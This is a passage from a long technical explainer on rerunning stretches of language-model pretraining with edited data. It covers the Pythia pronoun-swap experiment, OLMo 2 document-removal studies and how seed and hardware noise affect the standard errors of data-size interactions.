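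They also ran the edited models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, to see whether the edit had damaged general ability. Accuracy didn't fall much, which is reassuring, but LAMBADA is poorly suited to detecting the damage this edit is most likely to do. The missing word is usually a name or a noun, so a model that had almost stopped using "he" could still score well.

Average loss on ordinary text could also hide the problem. If one token in 100 is a masculine pronoun and the edited model gives those tokens a tenth of their former probability, the average loss rises by only 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.02, even though the model has become much worse at writing about men. A direct check would measure the loss on the pronouns themselves in unedited text.

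### Two accounts of why size matters

Biderman and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are less biased on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns. They also suggest that larger models are more biased on CrowS-Pairs because they are better at learning correlations in their training text, including the biased ones. Since they use greater capacity to explain both less bias and more bias, neither test could have counted against the general idea that capacity is the cause.

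Under both hypotheses, a larger model learns more from the same edited text, and the results of both tests fit that. CrowS-Pairs is weaker evidence because the larger models started with higher scores and had further to fall. On WinoBias, Biderman and colleagues describe the larger models as starting with less bias. If so, the larger fall in the 6.9B model's bias is better evidence that the edit affected that model more strongly.

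Whether larger Pythia models are more or less biased before any edit depends heavily on the test. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) gives fairness scores for the unedited deduplicated models on three sets of sentences. Higher scores are fairer. One set is Winogender, another test that pairs jobs with pronouns, and the third set avoids words associated with either gender.

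| Fairness score (%) | 70M | 410M | 1.4B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 14.6 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| Winogender | 11.7 | 27.9 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| Sentences without gendered language | 27.3 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 18.6 |

The WinoBias scores show no steady trend, and the 12B model (14.6%) is level with the 70M model. The larger models are generally fairer on Winogender, but the smallest model is the fairest on the sentences without gendered language. This measure scores WinoBias differently from the multiple-choice version, so these scores don't directly contradict the 2023 results. But they make a general claim like "larger Pythia models are less biased" hard to defend, and it is premature to explain that pattern by model capacity.

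### Weaker stereotypes or a general preference for "her"

The edit might have reduced the scores without weakening any link between jobs and gender. The multiple-choice version of WinoBias compares the probabilities of "him" and "her", and the edit turns "him" into "her" and usually turns "his" into "her" as well. The simplest thing for a model to learn from such text is to make "her" more likely everywhere.

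The effect on the score can be worked out. Let $h_m$ be the share of items about male-stereotyped jobs on which the model answers "him", and $h_f$ the share on which it answers "him" for female-stereotyped jobs. The stereotyped answer is "him" for the male-stereotyped jobs and "her" for the others, so if the test has equal numbers of both, the score is

$$S = \tfrac12\,[h_m + (1 - h_f)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(h_m - h_f).$$

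The score depends only on the gap between the two rates, so a model that always answers "her" ($h_m = h_f = 0$) scores 50%, the same as a model with no gender preference.

Log-odds can distinguish the two possible changes. Half the difference between the log-odds of $h_m$ and $h_f$ measures how strongly the model ties gender to jobs. Half their sum measures its general preference for "him", and a negative value means it prefers "her". In the following invented example, a model starts at 70% and two changes bring it down to 60%.

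| | "him" for male-stereotyped jobs | "him" for female-stereotyped jobs | Score | Job association | General preference for "him" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes weaken | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| "Her" becomes likelier everywhere | 25% | 5% | 60% | 0.92 | −2.02 |

In the last row, the model ties gender to jobs as strongly as before. The score falls only because the model now answers "her" so often that the job can make little difference. A developer who looked only at the score would report the same improvement in both cases.

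A general shift toward "her" can also raise the score. A model that initially used "him" for 95% of male-stereotyped jobs and 75% of female-stereotyped ones would score 60%. Lowering those rates to 80% and 40% would raise the score to 70%, and a further shift would bring it back down. So whether the score rises or falls depends on where the model started, and the size of the change is a poor measure of how much the stereotypes changed.

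The 6.9B model is harder to explain this way. With equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs, a score below 50% requires $h_f$ to be larger than $h_m$, so the model must answer "him" more often for librarians than for movers. A uniform preference for "her" can't produce that while the model still ties jobs to the usual genders. The model's associations between jobs and genders must have changed, unless the test items are unbalanced. If 55% of the items were about male-stereotyped jobs, a model that always answered "her" would score 45% and look anti-stereotypical.

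The swap could well have reversed the association. Text about movers and mechanics presumably contains more masculine pronouns than text about librarians and nurses, so the swap changes more of it. The model would then get more training toward "her" for the jobs it used to link with men, and with enough of that training it could start linking them with women. Developers would not want this, since a model that assumes every mechanic is a woman is still stereotyping. But it would show that the pretraining text controls the association, which is what Biderman and colleagues set out to test.

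CrowS-Pairs doesn't settle the question either, because a general shift toward "she" could move the overall score up or down. The shift makes the stereotyped sentence more likely in pairs where that sentence is about a woman, as in the example about the emotional team leader, and less likely in pairs where it is about a man. The direction depends on how many pairs of each type the test contains.

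Scoring male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs separately would distinguish the two explanations. This requires no further training because EleutherAI has released the edited models. A better edit for a new rerun would swap the pronouns in both directions in a random half of the documents. That would make "he" and "she" about equally common, both overall and beside each job, without changing the amount of text.

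### The learning rate during the edit

The edited text came when the learning rate was low. Under Pythia's published cosine schedule, the rate after a fraction $x$ of training, as a share of the peak, is

$$0.1 + 0.45\,(1 + \cos \pi x).$$

The 7% edit began at $x = 0.93$, where the cosine is −0.976 and the learning rate is about 11% of its peak. The 21% edit began at $x = 0.79$, where the cosine is −0.790 and the rate is about 19% of its peak. These figures leave out the short warmup at the start of training. On the faster-falling schedule that Tang and colleagues traced in version 1.0 of the training code, both edits would have run at 10% to 11% of the peak rate almost throughout.

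The learning rate averages about 10% of its peak over the last 7% of training, compared with 55% at the halfway point. Placing the same 21 billion tokens in the middle of training would have changed the weights roughly five times as much, but later training on ordinary text would have undone part of that change.

The edit still had a measurable effect, probably because pronouns are so common. If only one token in 200 were a masculine pronoun, each batch would contain about 10,500 swaps, and the 7% edit would contain over 100 million, all pushing the model in the same direction. Far fewer examples link a pronoun to a particular job, such as plumber. A model taking small steps for 10,000 batches would probably learn the general shift to "her" well before it relearned the pronouns for hundreds of separate jobs. The general shift is therefore the more likely explanation of the WinoBias scores,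 except perhaps at 6.9B.

Comparing the two edits to the 1.4B model could show how the effect grows with the amount of edited text. The longer edit covers three times as much text, and the learning rate summed over it is three to four times as high, depending on the version of the code. If the longer edit reduced bias by three or four times as much, the effect of the shorter one would have been far from its limit. If both reduced it by a similar amount, that would suggest the model had already adapted after the shorter edit's 21 billion tokens. Only the 1.4B model had both edits, so the experiment can't show whether a longer edit would shrink the gap between small and large models.

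The learning rate also varied with size. At the start of the 7% edit it was about 0.00011 for the 70M model and 0.000013 for the 6.9B model, roughly an eightfold difference. The 6.9B model responded more strongly despite its lower rate, so the learning rate isn't an obvious explanation for why the effect grew with size. But the comparison doesn't rule it out, because small changes to many parameters can greatly change a large model's behavior.

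### No control rerun and no repeats

Biderman and colleagues compare each model retrained on the edited data with the published one and report no control rerun on the original data. They loaded the optimizer state and kept the data order, so the main remaining worry is that some of the difference between the models is due to chance. Nadkarni and colleagues later repeated the same stretch of OLMo 2's training on identical batches and got different results each time. A control rerun at each model size would have shown how much WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs scores vary when the data stays the same.

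The paper also reports only one edited rerun for each size and length. It explains that EleutherAI didn't train Pythia several times with different seeds because 25 seeds would cost an estimated $10 million or so. That is a good reason not to repeat whole training runs, but repeating only the last 7% of training would cost far less. The estimate implies about $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, depending on whether it covers one or both versions of the Pile. At that price, a control rerun at all four sizes would take about 3,050 GPU-hours and cost $4,500 to $9,000. Ten repeats of the 70M rerun would take 360 GPU-hours.

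The WinoBias score fell in all five edited reruns, which would be unlikely if the edit did nothing (the probability is 1 in 32, assuming independent runs and even odds). The evidence that the effect grows with model size is much weaker, since it rests on the differences between four single runs. Judging that trend requires knowing how much bias scores vary between training runs that differ only in their seed.

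According to EleutherAI's README, as copied at Ecosyste.ms, at least one other lab has independently verified every result in the Pythia paper. The README doesn't name the lab or describe its methods. For the pronoun result, the lab may have only scored the released models again, which would confirm the measurements but not show whether a second rerun would produce the same model.

### What became of the edited models

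EleutherAI published the edited models and advises using them only to study how gendered pronouns influence a model's behavior. The longer 1.4B edit is listed separately as EleutherAI's *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023). Its weights date from March 9, 2023, about three weeks before the corrected Pythia models replaced v0. According to the paper, all its experiments use the corrected models, so the team presumably had those models before their release.

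Anyone reusing the edited models should still check which version they came from. They can do this by comparing the edited weights with the late checkpoints of both versions, since even 30,000 steps at a low learning rate should leave a model much closer to its starting point than to a separately trained model. The reversal in the 6.9B model's answers also suggests that it did not come from v0, because the steps at the end of its v0 schedule were probably too small to cause that change.

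Researchers seem to have made little use of these models since. EleutherAI's README lists four papers that use Pythia to study how training data determines behavior, and none of their titles concerns the pronoun edit. The page for the edited 70M model recorded six downloads in one month. Pythia Paths, the unofficial 2026 note, proposes comparing the original and edited 70M models as a before-and-after test that takes little compute. It describes the 2023 experiment as fairly strong evidence about this edit and these tests, but not about fairness in general.

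The idea of the pronoun swap has had more influence than the models trained with it. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2, swapping pronouns in both directions and scoring stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences separately. They see their results as corroborating the original.

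## Editing only the documents tied to the tested behavior

Pythia's pronoun swap changed text throughout the last stretch of training, including many documents that never mention a job. Nadkarni and colleagues published a narrower method in October 2025. They pick test questions that show the behavior at a checkpoint, find documents in the training data just before that checkpoint that could be responsible, change only those documents, and repeat that stretch of training. They tested the method on the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models in three studies, covering facts, gender bias and exam questions.

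### Selecting, matching and editing

As before, $M_t$ is a checkpoint and $D_t$ is the ordered text between $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of test items, each a question with its correct answer. The researcher has to choose three functions, which in simplified notation are

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{target}} = f_{\text{sel}}(\mathcal{E}), \quad D_t^{\text{match}} = g_{\text{match}}(\mathcal{E}^{\text{target}}, D_t), \quad D_t^{\text{int}} = g_{\text{int}}(D_t, D_t^{\text{match}}).$$

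$f_{\text{sel}}$ selects the items that show the behavior, $g_{\text{match}}$ finds the documents in $D_t$ related to those items, and $g_{\text{int}}$ edits or replaces those documents and leaves the rest of $D_t$ unchanged. The researcher then resumes training from $M_{t-1}$ on $D_t^{\text{int}}$, with the original optimizer state and learning rate schedule, and compares the resulting model with control reruns on the target items.

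The test set ParaRel contains facts like "Paris is the capital of France", each linking two names through a relation such as "is the capital of" or "is a citizen of". Nadkarni and colleagues give the model a prompt that stops just before the answer and rank the candidate answers by the probability the model assigns them. The model gets this item right if "Paris" ranks highest. Suppose the 1B model first gets it right at step 2,000.

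1. They check that the model was wrong at every earlier checkpoint and stays right at every later one up to step 10,000 (step 30,000 for the 7B model). This makes it less likely that they select a lucky guess.
2. They search the text of steps 1,500 to 2,000, about a billion tokens, for documents that contain both "Paris" and "France".
3. They replace each of those documents with an unrelated one from the next stretch of training.
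4. They resume from step 1,500 on the edited text, train for 500 steps, and ask the question again.

The search is crude. It matches a document about a Paris fashion show with a sponsor from the south of France but misses one that calls Paris "the French capital".

More than 96% of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens as the originals. The rest were a few tokens longer and pushed the text after them to the right. The overflow was cut from the end of the sequence, so other sequences did not shift.

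At least 80% of the items that met the definition of "learned" were correct by step 4,000 in OLMo 2 1B and by step 3,000 in OLMo 2 7B, so Nadkarni and colleagues needed closely spaced early checkpoints. They retrained the 1B model from scratch for 10,000 steps, saving it every 500, and trained the 7B model for 150 more steps from its checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000. All their edits fall within roughly the first 0.4% of pretraining.

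### Removing the documents that mention a fact

The fact study removed documents in two ways. The narrow edit replaced documents that contain both names in a fact (co-occurrences), and the broad edit replaced documents that contain either name. Each condition was run five times.

| Model and steps | Target items | Documents (tokens) replaced, both names | Documents (tokens) replaced, either name |
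|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% (6.1%) | 24.0% (37.3%) |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% (8.5%) | 35.0% (50.4%) |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% (4.7%) | 43.7% (53.4%) |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% (1.0%) | 17.3% (28.2%) |

The narrow edit lowered accuracy on the target items in all four stretches, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer for each relation. If the co-occurrences in each stretch had been the only reason the model learned these facts, accuracy would have fallen to the baseline. The broad edit suppressed learning completely at both model sizes.

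Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several reasons why some learning remained after the narrow edit. The model had already read billions of tokens before the edited stretch, and some of that text surely mentioned Paris and France together. The model may also combine information from separate documents, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that places it in France.

They also tried the reverse edit. For items that the model learned only in the next stretch of training, they moved later documents containing both names into the current stretch, replacing 1.3% to 9.9% of its documents. Accuracy rose well above the baseline in every case but never reached 100%, although the original model got all of these items right one checkpoint later.

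Using invented facts ensures that a model hasn't read about them before. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens and inserted texts about fictional people and places, among other changes. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and adjusted how often later batches would include them. The inserted texts came to 26 million tokens, and by the end the model correctly answered 25% of the questions about the invented facts. The researchers know every exposure, but their method required training on 210 billion tokens, while an edited rerun by Nadkarni and colleagues takes about one billion.

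### Swapping pronouns only beside stereotyped jobs

The gender bias study uses WinoBias in a form closer to its original purpose than Pythia's multiple-choice version. The model must choose which of two people a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, and bias is the model's accuracy on the stereotyped versions minus its accuracy on the anti-stereotyped ones.

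This removes the ambiguity in Pythia's result. The pronoun is already in the sentence and the model chooses between two professions, so a general preference for "her" does not by itself change the score. The gap closes only if the pronoun's gender has less influence on which profession the model picks. Even then, the model may pick the wrong profession, but it does so for "he" and "she" alike.

Nadkarni and colleagues selected the pairs in which the model got the stereotyped sentence right and the anti-stereotyped one wrong. They then searched the preceding text for documents that mention a profession from those pairs, and changed the stereotyped pronouns in them to the opposite gender. They used a program that analyzes grammar to choose between "her" and "hers" as a replacement for "his". They edited documents about male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions in separate reruns,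 three for each condition.

| Model and steps | Stereotype | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 5,500–6,000 | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 1B, 5,500–6,000 | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap shrank in all four cases. The gap started larger in the 1B model, and the edit reduced it more there. In the Pythia experiment, the larger models had responded more strongly.

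The comparison between sizes is weak evidence, though. The way the pairs were selected makes the gap 100 points at the selection checkpoint for a model of any size, so a larger gap in the 1B control reruns partly reflects how consistently the 1B model repeats its answers. The 7B results also come from only 18 pairs, so a single changed answer moves the gap by 5.6 points.

Editing every pronoun in a matching document also changes pronouns for people unrelated to the tested occupation, because the search doesn't check which person a pronoun refers to. If a news story quotes a male developer and then spends ten paragraphs on a male politician, the politician's pronouns are changed too. That may be why edits to up to 12% of the documents were needed to reach a few dozen test sentences.

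### Finding the documents with a search engine

Exam questions can rarely be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two standard search methods for three multiple-choice tests (the general exam MMLU and the science tests OpenBookQA and SciQ). The query was the question and its correct answer. BM25 scores documents by the keywords they share with the query. DPR, a neural method, turns the query and each document into vectors and scores their similarity. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with the lowest-scoring ones from the next stretch of the ranking. An exploratory test with 2,000 documents per question gave almost the same result.

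The table shows mean accuracy on the target items over three reruns, with the change from the control reruns in brackets.

| Test | Model | Control reruns | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% (−13.8) | 86.0% (−3.8) |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% (−38.0) | 57.1% (−27.7) |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% (−18.5) | 78.0% (−10.7) |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% (−12.7) | 70.0% (−8.0) |
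| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% (−41.5) | 59.4% (−30.4) |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% (−30.0) | 55.0% (−25.6) |

Every edit lowered accuracy, but never to the 25% to 28% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing the documents found by BM25 always lowered accuracy more than replacing those found by DPR, probably because BM25's documents were better matches. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated DPR's documents less relevant on every dataset. It judged that 10% to 61% of the top documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. Human labels on a small sample agreed with GPT-5 only moderately. The edits therefore removed many documents that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, and probably left in some that did.

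The edit's effect has to be measured against the control reruns. Nadkarni and colleagues chose items that the original model had answered correctly, yet the 7B model got only 78.0% of the OpenBookQA items right when they retrained it on the same text. The original model had only narrowly favored some of its correct answers, and the retrained model chose differently. If they had compared the edited model (65.3%) with the original checkpoint (100%), they would have attributed a drop of almost 35 points to the edit, when it caused about 13.

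Adding relevant documents found by BM25 raised the 7B model's accuracy on SciQ items it had not yet learned from 11.9% to 59.4%, and the 1B model's from 20.4% to 47.1%. Documents found by DPR helped less, and they slightly lowered the 1B model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, from 15.2% to 13.6%.

### Control items

An edited rerun could score worse on the target items only because the edit made the model worse at everything. To check for this in the fact study, Nadkarni and colleagues also scored control groups made up of all the test items they had not targeted. Each control group has roughly 9,000 of the about 9,250 items in the 12 relations they used. Accuracy on the control groups barely changed when they removed or added documents.

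That rules out general damage, but the control group differs from the target group in more than the edit. It includes facts that the model had known for some time and many that it didn't know, and a small disturbance is unlikely to change either. The model had started getting the target items right only within the last few hundred steps, so it was probably easier to make it get them wrong again. A closer control would be other items that the model learned at the same checkpoint. A researcher could split the newly learned items in half at random and remove the documents for only one half.

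Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used this kind of random assignment in a rerun of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining to test whether anyone can tell from a finished model that it trained on a particular document. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict. Most were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They randomly chose one document from each pair and inserted it in place of part of the original training text. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the 50 billion tokens. Everything else followed Ai2's own run, including the starting checkpoint, optimizer state and data order. Ai2's released model served as the control.

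Training once on a document raised the model's average log-probability per token by 0.022 more on that document than on its partner, or about 2% in probability per token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The partners also gained, though the model had never trained on them. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token, and inserted ones gained a further 0.023, for a total of 0.065. About two thirds of an inserted paper's gain therefore came from something other than training on that paper. The most likely source is the other inserted papers, since 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers. Differences in how the two runs executed may also have contributed, because Banaei and colleagues did not train their own control.

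The same kind of spillover could affect the fact study. Removing hundreds of documents about France may weaken what the model knows about Belgium, but that effect would be too diluted to detect in a control group of 9,000 items. This spillover would matter most to a researcher who wants to know what a particular document taught the model, and less to a developer who plans to filter out a whole topic anyway.

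When many items are edited at once, the documents changed for one item may also affect the results for another. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, modifying 1.8% of the text in total. They tested for interference by continuing training from checkpoints with changed data, and found it negligible for their ten experiments. The test did pick up known overlaps between some standard benchmarks, so it can detect interference. Their public package, *Pretrain Experiments*, continues training from an OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 checkpoint with texts inserted at chosen positions, then tests each new checkpoint.

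### How much to change

A small edit is easy to interpret but may do too little, because the model can learn the same thing from earlier text or from documents that the search missed. A large removal is more likely to change the behavior, but it also changes the mix of topics and the frequency of words, either of which could be the real cause. For example, Kandpal and colleagues (2023), cited by Nadkarni and colleagues, removed 30% of a pretraining dataset to take out the co-occurrences for a set of factual questions, and trained a model from scratch.

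The fact study ran into both problems. The narrow edit left most of the knowledge in place. The broad edit erased it, but replaced 28% to 53% of all tokens in the stretch, so the model had also read far less about countries, companies and famous people in general. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents mentioning the names cause the learning. The result fits that conclusion, but it can't show which of those documents the model learned from.

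In an extra test, they separated the topic from the fact by replacing the co-occurrence documents with others that express the same kind of relation between different names. For example, a text about Rome and Italy might replace one about Paris and France. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements, so the loss came from removing the specific pair of names rather than the topic.

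The number of edited tokens is a poor measure of an edit's size. Nadkarni and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies before and after each edit, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two versions share no tokens. The narrow fact edit of the 1B model at steps 2,500 to 3,000 replaced 8.5% of tokens and gave a divergence of 0.017. The swap of masculine pronouns in the same model changed only 0.6% of tokens but gave 0.021, because every change shifted the frequencies of the same few words in the same direction.

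Editing a single word in the training data can have a very large effect if the word is closely tied to the tested behavior. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B, before any post-training, solves far more math problems if its answer is made to start with a blank line and "Okay". In Ai2's midtraining data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (machine-written examples of working through a problem). They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mix and trained on it with the same starting checkpoint, data order and seed as a control run on the unedited mix.

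When Wang, Dravid and colleagues made the answer start with "Chicken", the control model solved 2.4% of the problems on MATH-500, a set of competition math questions, and the edited model solved 37.2%. The edited model could still write about chickens as birds or food. They found the same effect in a run on the full 100 billion tokens and repeated similar edits on another model, SmolLM3-3B. Their error bars show the spread between sampled answers from one trained model, so they don't indicate how much a second training run would differ.

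Removing "okay" from the data lowered the probability that the model would open with the word on its own from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. When the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves, the edited model still solved 38.3% of the problems, probably because the word already helped before midtraining began. To break the link between the word and solving problems, they had to teach the model a different use for it, so they made another version of the data in which "Okay," introduced short question-and-answer texts.

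Deleting documents related to a harmful behavior from late training may only make the behavior rarer in ordinary use, and users could still prompt for it. In that case, a test that samples ordinary answers would show a large data effect, while a test that supplies the opening words of the answer would show almost none.

### What two sizes can and can't show

Nadkarni and colleagues ran every study at 1B and 7B, and the effect nearly always went in the same direction at both sizes, so their main finding doesn't depend on one small model. But measuring the interaction between data and size requires making the same edit at both sizes, and their design changes several other things along with the size.

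The 1B reruns cover 500 steps and the 7B reruns 150. OLMo 2 7B uses larger batches, so the gap in tokens is smaller, at about 1.05 billion for the 1B reruns and 0.63 billion for the 7B reruns. The reruns also start at different points. In the MMLU study, the 1B model had trained on about 2 billion tokens before the edit and the 7B model on more than 8 billion, so the 7B model had far more opportunity to see the same facts. The target items and replaced documents also differ, because each model learns different items at different times.

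Model size alone can't explain the exam results, because the larger accuracy drop came at 7B on MMLU and at 1B on SciQ. Replacing BM25 documents on MMLU lowered accuracy by 13.8 points at 1B and 38.0 at 7B, which by itself would suggest that larger models depend more on the right documents. On SciQ, accuracy fell by 41.5 points at 1B and 30.0 at 7B, even though the edit replaced a larger share of the 7B model's documents (21.3% against 15.4%). The drop on OpenBookQA was also larger at 1B, by 5.8 points, but with about 50 target items at each size and three reruns, that difference could be chance. Which of the other differences explains the opposite results can't be determined from this design.

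The results for adding documents are more consistent. With BM25, the gains were larger at 7B on all three tests (40.1 points versus 7.8 on MMLU, 19.6 versus 7.5 on OpenBookQA, and 47.5 versus 26.7 on SciQ). Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to improve. This is plausible and fits the larger Pythia models' stronger response to the pronoun swap. But the 7B model was also further into its training each time, and a model that has trained on more text may learn a new fact more easily.

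A cleaner test would take a stretch of training in which both model sizes are trained on the same documents in the same order, and remove the same documents from both. It would then score both models on every item that those documents match, whether or not the model had just learned it. Pythia's shared batches would allow this at up to eight sizes, though its smaller models have learned few of the facts. With OLMo 2, the researcher would first have to check that the two sizes were trained on the same documents in that stretch.

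Bordt and Pawelczyk come closer to such a design by training models with 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters from scratch on the same modified data. They compare the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the released OLMo 2 1B, which is the same size and was trained on unedited data. No OLMo 2 model has been released at the other three sizes, so measuring the data effect there would require training another model on unedited data at each size.

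## How much two runs differ by chance

Rerunning training on the same data still gives different results, so a rerun with changed data shows the effect of the change only if it differs from the original run by more than a rerun with the same data would. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation among their OLMo 2 control reruns to noise from distributing the training across GPUs.

### Why identical batches give different models

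Because computers round after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and a large training run divides each batch among many GPUs. The partial sums don't always combine in the same order, so rounding can make the totals differ slightly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) attributes this partly to delays in reading memory and to differences in how GPU models divide up the work. Training then amplifies the differences, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding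 by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces a very different final model.

Among the OLMo 2 control reruns, the standard deviation of accuracy on the target exam questions was 0.8 to 2.0 points for the 1B model and 2.5 to 4.9 points for the 7B model. The noise is probably smaller on a whole exam, since the models had only just learned these questions. Still, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, two runs on identical data will typically differ by several points, which a researcher comparing one run on edited data with one control run could easily mistake for a data effect.

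The published model is also only one of the models that the same training could have produced, so it can't replace the control reruns. Several reruns show both the typical result and the spread around it.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

Reruns from a shared checkpoint show only the variation that arises after that checkpoint. To see how much whole training runs vary, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), using the same settings and source documents. With the original models, this makes ten seeds per size.

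Overall accuracy was mostly stable. The larger models beat the smaller ones on tasks that any of them could do, and the seeds of one size had similar scores. Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each new seed with those of the original using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, kappa stayed near 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Their total scores can be nearly equal all the same.

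An experiment that targets particular questions is much noisier than one that reports a score on the whole test. If a researcher picks the questions that a model trained with one seed answers correctly, a model trained on the same documents with another seed will get many of them wrong.

Two of the 410M runs (seeds 3 and 4) were outliers, with spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues call a run an outlier if its final accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size, and no other run met that definition. If EleutherAI had originally released one of these two as its only 410M model, a chart of accuracy against size would have had a misleading dip at 410M. The weight statistics of these runs deviated long before their scores fell, but predicting final accuracy reliably from such statistics was possible only after at least 120,000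 of the 143,000 training steps.

Gender bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable, because they are short or contain poor items, and that the models' actual bias varies less than the scores. Suppose, for example, that a test has 300 sentence pairs and a model has no firm preference on half of them. If the model from each new seed in effect chose at random on those 150 pairs, the score would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, even if every model had the same bias.

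They didn't test this explanation, but scoring the same models on a longer and better test would. The spread should shrink if the tests caused it, but if the models really differ, only more training runs can average it out. Both kinds of variation make a measured data effect less certain. One of the tests was the revised CrowS-Pairs, which Biderman and colleagues had used to score their pronoun swap.

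The PolyPythias spread probably overstates how much an edited rerun varies by chance, though. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the makeup of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences, so each seed produces different sequences. An edited rerun starts from the checkpoint's weights and uses the same batches apart from the edit. The release also includes six 160M runs that separate the two causes, three with only the data seed changed and three with only the starting weights changed. No comparable set exists for the 1.4B and 6.9B models in the pronoun experiment.

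### The standard error of an interaction

The interaction combines the scores of four cells, two model sizes with original and edited data. Suppose a researcher trains $n$ independent models for each cell, and that scores within a cell have a standard deviation of $s$. The mean of a cell then has a variance of $s^2/n$. The interaction adds two of the means and subtracts the other two. Variances add in both cases, so the variance of the interaction is $4s^2/n$, and its standard error is

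$$\text{SE} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a standard deviation $s$ of 2 points and three runs per cell, this is $4/\sqrt{3}$, or about 2.3 points. With one run per cell, as in the pronoun swap, it is 4 points, and the researcher can't estimate $s$ from the experiment.

The data effect at a single size compares only two cells, so its standard error is $s\sqrt{2/n}$, or 1.6 points in this example. Measuring the interaction with the same precision takes 24 runs, six in each of four cells, while the data effect takes six runs in total.

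The OLMo 2 exam experiments have three runs per cell, and the standard deviation differs between cells. The standard error is therefore the square root of one third of the sum of the four cells' variances. The table shows this calculation for the edit that replaced documents found by the keyword search BM25.

| Test | Data effect at 1B | Data effect at 7B | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
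| MMLU | −13.8 | −38.0 | −24.2 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | −18.5 | −12.7 | +5.8 | 4.2 |
| SciQ | −41.5 | −30.0 | +11.5 | 2.5 |

The interactions on MMLU and SciQ are 10 and 5 standard errors from zero, so chance variation between reruns is unlikely to explain them, even though three runs give only a rough standard deviation. The interaction on OpenBookQA is 1.4 standard errors from zero and could easily be noise.

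These standard errors describe two particular models. All the 7B repeats started from a single published run, so if that run was as unusual as the two 410M outliers, every repeat shares its peculiarities. A claim about 7B models in general requires runs that differ from the beginning of training, which is one reason the DataDecide grid uses several seeds.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can often reduce the noise without more runs by giving each edited run the same seed as a control run. Suppose three control runs score 58%, 60% and 62%, and the edited runs with the same seeds score 54%, 56% and 58%. Each group has a standard deviation of 2 points, but the edit lowered the score by exactly 4 points in every pair. The seed shifted both scores in a pair by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

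The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the scores of paired runs. If it is the same at both sizes, the standard error of the interaction becomes

$$\text{SE} = \frac{2s\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

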